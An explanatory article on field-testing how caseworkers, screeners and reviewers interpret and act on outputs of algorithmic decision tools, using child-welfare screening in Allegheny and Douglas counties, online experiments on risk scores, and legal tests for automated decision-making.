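# Testing in live use how people interpret and act on the outputs of algorithmic decision tools

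## What happens between an algorithm's output and a decision

An algorithmic decision tool is software that gives a person a score, alert, ranking or recommendation about a case and leaves the decision to that person. Judges get such scores when they decide whom to release before trial, and child-protection agencies, clinics and welfare offices use similar tools to sort incoming cases. Developers mostly test how well a tool predicts, but its effect also depends on how people interpret and act on its output, and accuracy figures give little indication of how they will do that. Field testing means studying how people respond to the output while the tool is in use on real cases.

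### One call to a hotline

Suppose a teacher calls the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and reports that a pupil keeps coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. The call screener records the allegation, looks up the household in the county's records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model the county has used since 2016, which produces a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees the score alongside the allegation and the family's history, and recommends either an investigation ("screening in") or none ("screening out"). According to *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), which is based on observing screeners at work there, a supervisor then receives the recommendation, the score and the case report and makes the final decision. If the supervisor screens the report in, it goes to a caseworker.

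The tool sometimes shows a label instead of a number. Under the rules in Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), screeners see "high-risk protocol" instead of a score of 18 to 20 if a child under 16 lives in the home, and "low-risk protocol" instead of a score of 1 to 12 if all the children are 7 or older. It therefore helps to distinguish the model's internal calculation from the output, which is what the tool shows the user. The user, or decision-maker, is the person who receives the output and takes or signs the decision (here both the screener and the supervisor). The decision subjects are the people whom the decision is about (here the pupil's family).

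Five links connect the model's calculation to what finally happens to the child, and each of them can fail.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that after Allegheny County launched its screening tool, some live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced.

The screener then has to interpret the score, which estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The county's public web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes it as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm" within two years. The two differ because plenty of harm never reaches a judge. A hurried screener might easily take a score of 17 as a measure of how likely today's allegation is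 to be true, which is different from both.

A screener can also read the score correctly but decide badly, by dismissing a useful warning or by trusting a low score when the caller has just described something alarming. Staff then have to carry out the decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners sent about 45% of reports for investigation both before and after the launch, probably because the county investigates as many as its staff can manage. If a tool persuaded screeners to investigate many more families, the county would presumably not have enough staff to make the visits.

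The visit itself may or may not help. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that, after the launch, 56% of investigated referrals ended without the county accepting the family for services. Some of those visits may still have helped, and some may only have frightened people. Finding out would require comparing the child's life after a visit with the same child's life without one, but only one of the two ever happens. Statisticians call each of these a potential outcome, meaning what would happen in a case under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision.

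### Following the score and ignoring it

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the tool's recommendation. A final decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. Agencies like these figures because they come directly from the case-management system, but they are a poor guide to the tool's influence, which is the share of decisions that would have been different if the user had not seen the output.

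Allegheny's records show that agreement with a tool can be much higher than the tool's influence on decisions. Before the tool existed, screeners investigated 58% of the referrals that the model would have put in its top band, where screening in later became the default. After the launch they investigated 71%. Anyone who saw only the second figure might credit the tool with agreement that mostly predated it. The 13-point rise is a better guide to influence, but still a rough one, because other things may have changed at the same time and decisions that flipped in opposite directions cancel out.

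Influence can be good or bad. Automation bias means following an output when the user's other information should have led to a different decision. Algorithm aversion means disregarding an output that would have improved the decision. (Some psychologists keep the second term for people who have seen the algorithm make mistakes. The wider sense is more practical here, because an agency seldom knows why somebody ignored a score.)

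Most real use probably lies somewhere between these two. *Human vs Machine*, Thea Snow's essay for the research and innovation foundation Nesta, offers a framework for describing it. Snow starts from Herbert Simon's term "satisficing", which means settling for a good-enough choice when time and information are short, and coins "artificing" for what remains of it when an algorithm is involved. Her example is Molly, an imaginary social worker who takes calls for a London borough.

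In expert artificing, Molly combines the tool with professional judgment. The tool rates a child who has missed a week of school as low risk, but Molly has 20 years of experience and the mother sounds to her on the phone like someone in an acute psychosis, so she escalates the case. In biased artificing, she combines the tool with a bias. A neighbour reports shouting and crying, and the tool again rates the risk as low, but Molly escalates the case because a colleague told her that morning about a child who died after a similar report. In deference, she follows the tool despite her misgivings. It rates the risk as low for a child who has had bruises for three weeks, and she closes the case. In disregard, she resents the tool and does not read its briefing.

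The scheme is useful for testing because it distinguishes the first two Mollys by their reasons, which a count of overrides doesn't show. Both leave the same record, a low rating and an override, and the second might even turn out to be right about the family. Deference is also hard to detect from records because it looks exactly like well-judged agreement.

Snow followed up the essay with interviews in *From satisficing to artificing* and found that professionals most often combined the tool with their own judgment. Aversion was the second most common pattern, and deference was rare. The interviews probably understate deference somewhat, because few professionals will tell an interviewer that they do whatever the computer suggests.

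### What tests on past data establish

Before launch, developers usually run the model on old cases whose outcomes they know. Such a test can show that the model ranks cases better than the method already in use. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes how researchers in California compared a predictive model with the checklist that caseworkers were filling in. Of the 7% of children the model ranked as riskiest, 74.9% entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group identified with the checklist.

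That advantage is real, but it concerns only the ranking. Caseworkers might already have known about most of those children from the call, in which case a better ranking would change little. Agencies and courts also decide which children enter foster care, so a model can predict placement well partly by picking up their habits. Old cases have gaps, too, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, a problem known as selective labels. For example, nobody learns whether a defendant kept in jail would have come back for trial. A test on stored records also could not have caught Allegheny's zeros, which arose in the live system.

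An agency can run a tool silently, computing and recording its output for live cases without showing it to anyone who decides them. Silent running tests the data feed and provides a record of unaided decisions to compare with those made later with the tool. It cannot show how people respond to the output, because they never see it.

### Green and Chen's experiments

Two online experiments from 2019, by now part of the subject's history, showed how much that response matters. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built a model to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial. On past data it did about as well as the tools in American courts, with an AUC of 0.67. (Take one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who did not: the model gives the first a higher risk about 67% of the time, where a coin would manage 50%.)

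They then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept 554 who passed their checks. Each worker read short profiles of 25 defendants from a pool of 500 and estimated each defendant's risk in steps of 10%. About half the workers, chosen at random, also saw the model's prediction. Pay depended on accuracy. Each estimate earned 1 − (estimate − outcome)², so an estimate of 50% always earned 0.75.

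The score helped, but people who saw it still did worse than the model alone. People without the score averaged 0.756, people with it 0.786, and the model alone 0.807. With the cut-off at 50%, the false positive rate was 17.7% for people without the score, 14.8% for people with it, and 10.1% for the model.

The effect of the model's predictions also differed by defendants' race, which was less expected. For each defendant, Green and Chen calculated (t − c) / (r − c), where c is the average guess without the model's prediction, t is the average guess with it, and r is the prediction itself. If the average guess is 30% without the prediction and 37% with it, and the model predicts 40%, the ratio is 0.7. Green and Chen call this ratio influence, but "pull" is a safer word because the ratio measures how far guesses move, not how many decisions change. When the model's prediction was lower than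 the unaided guess, the pull was about the same for black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When it was higher, the pull was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. Participants also guessed above the model's prediction for 30.0% of black defendants and 22.0% of white ones.

The first gap is small in percentage points. The score raised the average guess by 7.5 points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a difference that is not statistically significant when results are averaged by defendant. Double counting may also explain part of the pattern, since participants added risk for prior arrests and convictions that were already included in the model. Still, race was not one of the model's inputs, and no test of the model's accuracy would have revealed either gap.

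Later that year Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, kept the model fixed and varied how people saw it. They had 1,156 participants judge defendants and 732 judge loan applicants, with 40 cases each. One group saw no score and another saw the plain number. The other four groups found the answer form already set to the model's prediction, or guessed before seeing the score and then revised, or got an explanation with the score, or learned the true outcome after every case. The average rewards for the most telling conditions were these:

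| What participants saw | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Plain score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own guess first, then score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score, then true outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| (Model alone) | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Giving participants feedback removed nearly all of the benefit for defendants. After seeing that each person either did or did not offend, participants made guesses closer to 0% and 100%. Explanations brought no significant gain over the score alone. In all five conditions that showed a score, predictions that pushed guesses upward had a stronger effect on guesses about black defendants, and the difference was significant in three. Having participants guess before they saw the score reduced that gap from 0.38 to 0.07.

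### Why online workers cannot stand in for professionals

These numbers are a poor basis for predicting decisions in a courtroom or at a hotline. Participants in the first experiment spent about 20 minutes on the task, were paid an average of $3.54, and made guesses that had no effect on whether anyone went to jail. Allegheny's intake office makes more than 80 decisions a day, and *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that such organisational pressures and shortages shape how workers decide, an influence that isolated trials miss.

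The participants also saw only the model's five inputs plus race and gender. This gave them little basis for correcting the model, so it is hardly surprising that they lost money when they departed from its output. A screener, by contrast, has spoken to the caller and may have learned something that the model's inputs leave out.

It is also unclear which way the results would shift if judges replaced online workers. Judges may rely on a score less. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than one in ten judges thought a statistical assessment could beat their own predictions. But judges see a defendant's face and name, which could widen the racial gap. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, themselves call such experiments "no substitute for in situ evaluations" and recommend them for identifying problems to look for in practice.

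*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which caseworkers discussed 207 reports, some with a risk score and some without. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly passed over those in the middle. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In the first online experiment, by contrast, participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment, with an average pull of 0.61. This comparison is loose because the studies used different measures. The Colorado recordings also began soon after the tool was introduced, so they don't show whether it affects practised users differently from first-time users (a habituation effect).

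### What to ask in the field

A field test can show what users understand the output to mean, what they do differently because of it, whether it improves their decisions, and whether the people they make decisions about fare better.

A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the next. Screeners may understand a score perfectly and ignore it, as the caseworkers in Colorado often ignored middling ones. Or they may follow it and identify more families who qualify for services, without those services helping the children. An agency's own files are rarely enough to answer the fourth question, because they mostly record what the agency did. A randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, instead used hospital records to compare how often children were admitted with injuries.

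## Telling whether a tool decides or only informs

Agencies nearly always describe their tools as aids. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS), for example, describes its screening tool as "designed to support, not replace, professional judgment". Whether that is accurate depends on both what staff are allowed to do with the output and what they actually do with it, because staff who are free to ignore a score may still always follow it.

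### Five roles for the same score

A tool's formal role can range from a score that staff look up if they want to, to a system that acts by itself.

| Role | What the user sees | What happens if the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Information on request | Nothing, until the user asks for the score | No decision |
| Score always shown | A number beside the case file | No decision |
| Recommendation | A proposed decision, such as "investigate" | No decision |
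| Default | A form already set to the proposed decision, which the user can change by giving a written reason | The proposed decision goes ahead |
| Automatic action with later review | A notice that the system has acted | The action stands |

The biggest step from informing to deciding is between a recommendation and a default. Somebody still has to choose whether to follow a recommendation, but under a default, a tired user who clicks through the form produces the same result as one who read the file and agreed.

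A recommendation also differs from a bare score. A screener who sees 14 out of 20 has to decide whether 14 is high enough to justify a visit. If the tool displays "investigate" instead, a manager or developer has already chosen the cut-off, and the screener may not know what it is.

A tool can have more or less influence on decisions than its formal role suggests. A judge might look up an optional score in every case and always follow it, while staff elsewhere might override a default every day.

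### Where the Allegheny tool sits

The Allegheny tool has two of these roles at once. The protocol labels described earlier replace the number on the screen and also set a default decision. According to Allegheny County DHS, "high-risk protocol" sets the form to "screen in", and "low-risk protocol" sets it to "screen out". Intake supervisors can override either default and regularly do. All other households get a plain number and no default. These include households scoring 13 to 17, but also, for example, a household with a score of 5 and a toddler, who is too young for the low-risk protocol. These were the rules in April 2024, and the county has changed them several times since 2016.

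The low-risk default is closer to a final decision than the high-risk one because nobody visits the family. If a supervisor wrongly leaves it in place, the county may not learn of the mistake unless someone calls again. When the high-risk default is the mistake, an investigator visits the family and may find nothing wrong.

The tool's reach is limited in other ways. The county designed it for general protective services referrals, which the county may dismiss without an investigation. These made up 79% of referrals in 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Once a supervisor orders an investigation, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. The score can lead to an investigation, but it plays no direct part in a decision to open a case or remove a child.

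A rule's name may not show whether staff have to follow it. In the tool's early years the county called the top-band default "auto screen-in", and some documents called it "mandatory". According to the 2019 summary, staff were not required to screen in flagged referrals, and the concurrence rate for those referrals was 61% between December 2016 and November 2018. Staff departed from the rule in the other 39% of cases, so in practice it was a default, and not an especially strong one.

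### Why agreement does not measure influence

Staff went along with the default 61% of the time, but they would have investigated many of those families anyway, so that figure doesn't measure how many decisions the default changed.

Suppose staff agree with tool A in 95% of cases, and would have made the same decision in 93% of cases without it. They agree with tool B in 80% of cases, and would have done so in 50% without it. Tool B has more influence on their decisions, because it raised agreement by 30 percentage points and tool A raised it by only 2. Ranking the tools by agreement alone would wrongly put tool A first.

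Even these differences are only lower bounds on influence. Take 1,000 cases with tool A, where agreement rises from 930 to 950. Perhaps 20 decisions moved towards the recommendation and none moved away. But perhaps 70 moved towards it and 50 moved away, because the score irritated someone or prompted a closer look at the file, which turned up a reason to depart. Agreement still rises by 20, although 120 decisions changed. For a yes-or-no decision, if *t* is the share of cases that move towards the recommendation and *w* the share that move away, then

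change in agreement = *t* − *w*

influence = *t* + *w*

Influence can equal the change in agreement, if all the movement is in one direction, but it can never be smaller.

The same figures also give an upper bound on the share of decisions each tool changed. A changed decision must have differed from the recommendation at least once, either without the output or with it, so the share is at most the sum of the two disagreement rates. That sum is 12% for tool A (7% plus 5%) and 70% for tool B (50% plus 20%). Tool A therefore changed between 2% and 12% of decisions, and tool B between 30% and 70%. These ranges do not overlap, so B changed more decisions than A, regardless of how many changes toward and away from the recommendation cancelled out.

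Bounds calculated from real data can be too wide to be much use. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that 58% of cases in Allegheny's top band were investigated before the launch and 71% after. Assuming nothing else changed in the meantime, the tool's influence in that band was between 13% and 71%.

The baseline is also easy to get wrong. The county says that before the tool, screeners dismissed one in four of the highest-risk cases, which implies that they investigated about 75% of them instead of 58%. Estimates of agreement after the launch also vary, from the county's 61% to roughly 75% in a 2018 study by Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the "mandatory" decisions. Mixing these sources could produce anything from a 14-point fall in agreement to a 17-point rise. The sources probably differ in which referrals they count and over what period.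 To get a usable lower bound, an agency needs to take the rates before and after the launch from the same kind of case, with the same definition of the top band.

The agreement rate does show how often staff changed the decision compared with full automation. If an agency let the tool act alone, every decision would match the recommendation, so each override is a decision that staff changed. Staff overrode 5% of tool A's recommendations and 20% of tool B's. Few outcomes with tool A depended on either the tool or the staff, because the two would mostly have reached the same decision separately.

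### Signs that review is nominal

Staff who follow a tool in 95% of cases may be reading every file and finding that the tool is usually right, or they may be clicking "accept" without reading the file. Finding out which requires evidence about how they review cases.

Review time is the easiest evidence to collect, because case-management systems usually log when a reviewer opens a file and when they sign it off. If a file takes ten minutes to read and most reviewers sign after 40 seconds, they are not reading it. A short time in a single case proves little, since some cases are easy and experienced staff know which page to turn to. Comparing typical times with and without the tool is more informative. In a Colorado trial summarised by Allegheny County DHS, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman estimated that a screening algorithm cut processing time per referral by about 5%. Staff who had stopped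 reading the files would probably have saved much more time.

Reviewers also need information beyond the score and the facts that went into it. Green and Chen's online workers had almost none. System logs can show whether reviewers open the documents that might contradict the output, which is better evidence than a policy that gives them access.

Reviewers may also have the authority to override a tool on paper but not in practice. An agency can check who has overridden the tool in the past year and what happened to those decisions. If two senior people made nearly all the overrides, the other reviewers may not believe that they are allowed to disagree with the tool. If managers reversed most of the overrides, reviewers may in fact have little authority to disagree.

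Disagreeing with the tool usually takes more effort than following it. Some Allegheny screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. This evidence comes from interviews, and supervisors there regularly override the defaults, so the pressure is far from compulsion. But a form that asks for a written reason only when someone disagrees makes agreement the quickest way to finish a case. Dropping this requirement would leave the agency with a poorer record of why staff disagree. A fairer arrangement is to ask for a short reason in a sample of cases, whether or not the reviewer agrees with the tool.

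The last sign is whether reviewers see the case before the tool's output. An Allegheny screener hears the allegation before running the tool, and so can form a view first. The supervisor, who has the power to override the tool, gets the score and the case report together, and so may never consider the case without the score.

An agency can learn more by asking reviewers to record a provisional decision in a sample of cases before they see the output. Comparing provisional and final decisions gives *t* and *w* separately, so they can't cancel each other out. However, people who have committed to an answer may be slower to abandon it, so the measured influence may be lower than in ordinary use.

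None of these signs is conclusive. A reviewer who works quickly and rarely overrides the tool may simply be good at the job. Seeing whether staff still follow wrong outputs would be stronger evidence, and Allegheny's display fault provided an accidental test of this.

### Legal tests based on the reviewer

Several laws apply special rules to decisions that a machine takes alone, and most define those decisions by what the human did.

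Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. The clearest breach is a decision that no person looked at. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over such decisions about its drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber's systems suspended drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, and that the authority said a computer sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. Uber replies that suspensions were usually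 brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber has appealed.

That is partly a dispute about facts, and access logs are the obvious evidence. If no employee opened a driver's account before the block took effect, the decision was automated. If an employee did open it, the remaining question is what that employee did. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, a commentary on the case, warns that routinely approving a system's recommendation is unlikely to count as enough human involvement.

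Article 22 remains in force for now. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a position on amending the GDPR on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but that position is only a basis for negotiation.

The UK has replaced the article. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". In most cases, a UK organisation whose human review turns out to be nominal can therefore keep using the tool if it adds safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use special category data, such as health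 records.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reads "meaningful" quite strictly. Its draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists what the human should do and be able to do:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
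- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take account of the relevant data behind the decision.

The human should meet these criteria in every case, before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record how the human was involved. The ICO rejects ad hoc spot checks because the unchecked cases receive no human involvement. In one of its examples, the ICO treats a decision as automated when a bank's algorithm decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit and a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result.

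On this reading, automatic action with later review always counts as automated, however careful the review. A default may or may not count as automated. If staff examine every application that a tool flags but let the others through unread, the decisions on the unread applications are also automated, however well staff handle the flagged ones. The software alone decided the unread applications, and approving a benefit has legal effects just as refusing one does.

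Field evidence has to be collected for each case, because a 95% rate of agreement between staff and the tool doesn't show whether anyone read a particular file. If logs show that nobody opened a tenth of the files before the decisions took effect, those decisions count as automated, even if staff reviewed the rest thoroughly.

A reviewer's involvement can be meaningful even if they rarely disagree with the tool. In another of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement even though the manager followed the flag. That seems right, since requiring a quota of overrides would push reviewers to disagree with correct outputs. But the ICO's approach leaves organisations room to describe a glance as a review, and its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence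 that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The ICO's guidance on automated decisions was not final in late 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising from 13 November, still lists the guidance as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

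California has a similar test for businesses. Its privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Access logs and override records can help show whether reviewers do this analysis and have this authority. A comprehension test is needed to check whether they can interpret the output, because a training certificate doesn't show that. The regulations apply to businesses, so they wouldn't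 cover a county hotline in California.

### Legal tests based on the tool's weight

Under EU law, a tool can count as making a decision even when a person appears to review its output carefully. The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21, December 2023) concerned a German credit agency that sends lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, neither company might have to answer for the automated part, since the bank could say its staff made the decision and the agency could say the bank did.

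The Court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. This is an agreement rate for poor scores only, and like any agreement rate, it doesn't show that the score caused the refusals. Lenders might have refused most of the same people after reading their bank statements. Better evidence would come from applicants with a poor score and an otherwise strong file. If lenders refuse them too, they are drawing strongly on the score. If lenders often approve them, or reach much the same decisions when the score is missing, the score only informs their decisions.

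Allegheny is not subject to the GDPR, but for comparison, its staff follow a default in 61% of cases, far fewer than "almost all". The judgment also concerns contracts, and it is less clear how far its wording applies to a public agency deciding whether to visit a family.

Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act also turns on the tool's weight. The Act lists high-risk uses in its Annex III, including decisions about public benefits and creditworthiness. A system on the list escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. To qualify, it must do one of four modest jobs:

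- a narrow procedural task
- improving work that a person has already finished
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a preparatory task for an assessment.

The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. A score that predicts how a particular person will behave is profiling, so evidence of low influence would not exempt most of the tools discussed here. It could help exempt a tool that indexes documents or checks finished decisions for inconsistencies. For a checking tool, timestamps should show that staff complete their own assessment before the alert appears, and records should show a proper review whenever they change it afterwards. If staff start waiting for the alert before deciding, the tool is no longer checking finished decisions,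 which was the basis for its exemption. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, as National Law Review notes, so organisations have time to collect this evidence first.

Australia goes further by applying its disclosure duty to tools that only inform decisions. From 10 December 2026, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies certain uses of personal information by a computer program that makes or informs a decision. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026) explains that the program must be "substantially and directly related" to a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or interests. According to the regulator's guidance, a program can meet the "substantially" requirement if it is a key factor in a human's decision.

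Tool B would almost certainly be a key factor. Tool A is harder to classify. It changed as few as 2% of decisions, so an organisation could argue that it hardly mattered. But if staff consult it every time and cite it in their reasons, it is a key factor in how they decide, even though most of them would have reached the same decision without it. "Draws strongly" in the SCHUFA judgment can be read in the same two ways. An influence rate is not enough to settle which reading applies, so an organisation also needs to examine staff's written reasons and watch them at work to learn how they use the output in their reasoning.

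## Finding out what users take an output to mean

An agency can't easily tell whether staff give a score too much weight unless it knows what they think the score measures. A screener who reads 16 out of 20 as an 80% chance that a parent is hurting a child has good reason to send an investigator every time. An agency can learn how staff read an output by asking them test questions, having them think aloud over a case, recording their discussions or watching them work. Test questions take the least effort and are a sensible place to start, because observers can later listen for the misunderstandings found in the wrong answers.

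### A comprehension test for a 1-to-20 score

Douglas County, Colorado, introduced a tool called the Decision Aide in 2019. Its developers explain in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) how they built the score and what they told staff about it. Those details, with the removal rates and data sources that Eiermann and colleagues report, are enough to write a test of what caseworkers take the score to mean and to mark their answers.

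| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answers to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In your own words, what does the score predict, and over what period? | That the authorities will remove a child from the home within two years of the report | "Abuse"; "how bad things are"; "whether the caller is right"; no period given |
| 2. Of 100 children who score 8, about how many will the authorities remove within two years? | Fewer than 5 | 8 (the score as a percentage); 40 (the score as a fraction of 20) |
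| 3. One child scores 18 and another scores 9. What follows? | Removal is more likely for the first child | The first child is suffering worse harm (the score as severity); removal is exactly twice as likely |
| 4. Two reports list the same people in the same roles. One alleges a slap, the other a broken arm. Which scores higher? | Neither | The broken arm (the score as severity, or as a reading of today's allegation) |
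| 5. A family scores 19. Does that show that today's allegation is probably true? | No | Yes (the score as evidence about today's allegation) |
| 6. A father has an adult conviction for drunk driving. Does it raise the score? | No, the model does not use parents' criminal records | Yes |
| 7. A report names a girl as the victim and also lists her two brothers. Could its score of 17 come from a brother? | Yes, a report gets the highest score of any child on it | No |

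Staff should answer alone, with their usual screen, and submit their answer to the first question before they see the others, which reveal it. Any multiple-choice version needs a "don't know" option, because lucky guesses inflate the results. For example, if 55% of staff pick the right answer out of four, and everyone who didn't know guessed at random, the share who knew, *k*, satisfies *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 = 0.55, so only 40% knew.

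A thoughtful person can get the fifth question wrong. The score mostly summarises records of the family's history with the agency, which the team has already read. A long history may well make a new allegation more believable, but anyone who treats the score as further evidence counts that history twice.

Writing the answer key can also expose mistakes in the training. Trainers told Douglas County staff that the scores would not reflect anything about the current allegations. This was nearly right, but 26 of the model's 460 predictors came from the current report, including how many victims and alleged perpetrators it listed. The fourth question therefore keeps the people and their roles the same. The developers also trained the final model to predict removal "if screened in", so, strictly, the score estimates what will happen if the county investigates. A screener who takes it as the risk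 of leaving a family alone has misread it, and the county's short definition would not have prevented that mistake.

People who get a good mark can explain the score when asked, but they may not think of the explanation while working. The Douglas County screen displayed a chart of removal rates beside the score, so a caseworker could have read the answer to the second question from it. But in the meetings that Eiermann and colleagues studied, caseworkers discussed only the score.

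Snow interviewed people who had received the same training in the same tool, and some understood it well while others barely understood it. One, asked how the tool produced its risk score, replied, "I have no clue." The people who ignored their tool mostly understood it poorly. They may have ignored it because they didn't understand it, in which case better training might help, or they may never have learned how it worked because they ignored it. The 13 interviews aren't enough to establish which came first.

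### Thinking aloud over a case

In a think-aloud session, a caseworker handles a case as usual while saying whatever comes to mind. The observer notes when the output appears and, if the caseworker goes quiet, says only "keep talking". The observer leaves questions such as "Why did you do that?" until the end, because asking them earlier would invite a tidy justification. Afterwards, the observer marks each remark about the output in the recording, noting what the caseworker took the output to mean, what they compared it with and whether their view of the case then changed.

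Live cases are best because the decision matters, but a screener can't narrate her thoughts while a caller is on the line. She can do it straight afterwards, while watching a replay of her screen. If she thinks aloud while making a live decision, a colleague should check it, since talking may distract her.

Talking may also make people slower and more careful than usual. The agency can partly check for this by comparing the session with the same person's ordinary work, as recorded in the case-management system. If a screener takes 12 minutes over a case while talking and normally takes four, she is working differently in the session. Silence is also hard to interpret, because an experienced screener may glance at a score, adjust her view slightly and never mention it.

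The reasons people give for a decision may not be the ones that led to it. In her interviews, Snow gave each professional three realistic invented cases and asked them to talk through their decisions. One woman, whose tool raised warning flags about children, had said earlier in the interview that even five flags would not be what guided her decision. Snow then gave her a case in which a child she knew and had no concerns about had five flags. The woman said she would investigate immediately, because five flags were "very significant".

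Snow suspects that caution about children, rather than trust in the tool, may explain this answer. Either way, the woman's description of her own practice did not predict what she said about a specific case less than an hour later. But she was responding to an invented case, not making a real decision, and only eight of the 13 professionals worked at sites that were actively using the tool.

About three months before launch, Douglas County ran a test closer to real work. Caseworkers, supervisors and managers held mock meetings over recent calls that the developers had scored afterwards. They made a decision, saw the score, discussed whether to change their minds, and then learned what the real team had decided and what had happened to the family. Vaithianathan and colleagues report strong agreement that the scores helped staff look beyond the allegation and think more critically. Several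 times, staff identified how their thinking would have differed without the score.

The recordings from real meetings contain little of this. Perhaps staff were more receptive in the mock meeting because managers and developers were in the room, or because learning how each case turned out made the scores more interesting. A mock meeting can reveal confusing displays and awkward procedures, but it does not reliably predict how much staff will use the tool later.

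### Recording deliberations in Douglas County

Teams that make decisions together already think aloud. In Colorado, state rules require a group of staff to discuss most reports, and in Douglas County each group had at least one supervisor and two caseworkers. Recording these discussions captures how staff reason about real families without setting anyone an artificial task. The recordings take a lot of transcription, must be kept strictly confidential, and miss anything that nobody says.

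The recordings came from a randomised trial. Each morning an administrator used an online randomiser to decide which teams would see scores. Every team read the family's history and the new report, then discussed them. Teams with access formed an initial view before opening the score, then made their final decision. This order made their transcripts unusually informative, since they contained the team's view both before and after it saw the score.

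The county failed to save 11 of the 52 recordings properly, which left 41. Each covered between one and ten reports. Research assistants transcribed the discussions and timed each stage, and senior researchers settled any differences between them. Eiermann and colleagues analysed the content using open coding, which groups remarks into themes that emerge from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. They did this twice, independently, and resolved disagreements through written memos. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, though some reports took one minute and others 40.

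All the caseworkers had three hours of training, but some admitted they hadn't read the materials or didn't understand what the scores meant. One explained a high score as "there's a lot of risk factors". Usually one person in the room could explain the score, so a team might interpret it correctly even if most of its members would fail a written test.

Caseworkers expected a parent's court record to raise the score, although the model did not use court records. They could see these records themselves and seem to have assumed that the model could too. Teams also liked to guess the score before opening it. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8, heard that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to "stick with 8". An agency could turn this guessing into a test by asking staff to write down a guess and a reason before each score appears. Repeated errors in the same direction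 would show what staff wrongly believe the model counts.

Caseworkers called mid-range scores neutral or useless. They had to either assign a report for investigation or screen it out, so they couldn't treat such a score as a reason to wait. One team was unsure about a complicated report, saw that it had a mid-range score of 8, and took the score as reflecting their own uncertainty.

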